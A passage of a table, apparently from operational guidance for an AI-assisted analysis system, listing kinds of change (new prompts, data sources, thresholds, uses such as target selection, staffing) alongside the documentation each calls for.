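| A new prompt for a language model | Examples of answers that changed |
| A new data source or search component, which *RAGFlip* (2026) examines as a cause of new errors even when the language model stays the same | What the source covers, how old it is, and which answers got worse |
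| A new threshold or display | What the screen now hides or shows |
| A new warning or automatic action | What it does and doesn't check, and how to stop it |
| A new region, season or type of target | Test results for those conditions, or a warning that there are none |
| A new use for the outputs, such as choosing targets instead of counting vehicles | Stricter checks and new limits on who may waive them |
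| A newly discovered fault | The condition, the visible sign and the action |
| Fewer staff, or the loss of tools for manual work | A fallback that the remaining people can carry out |
| New operators, or a move to a site with a separately updated copy | The current page for that copy, and practice with it |
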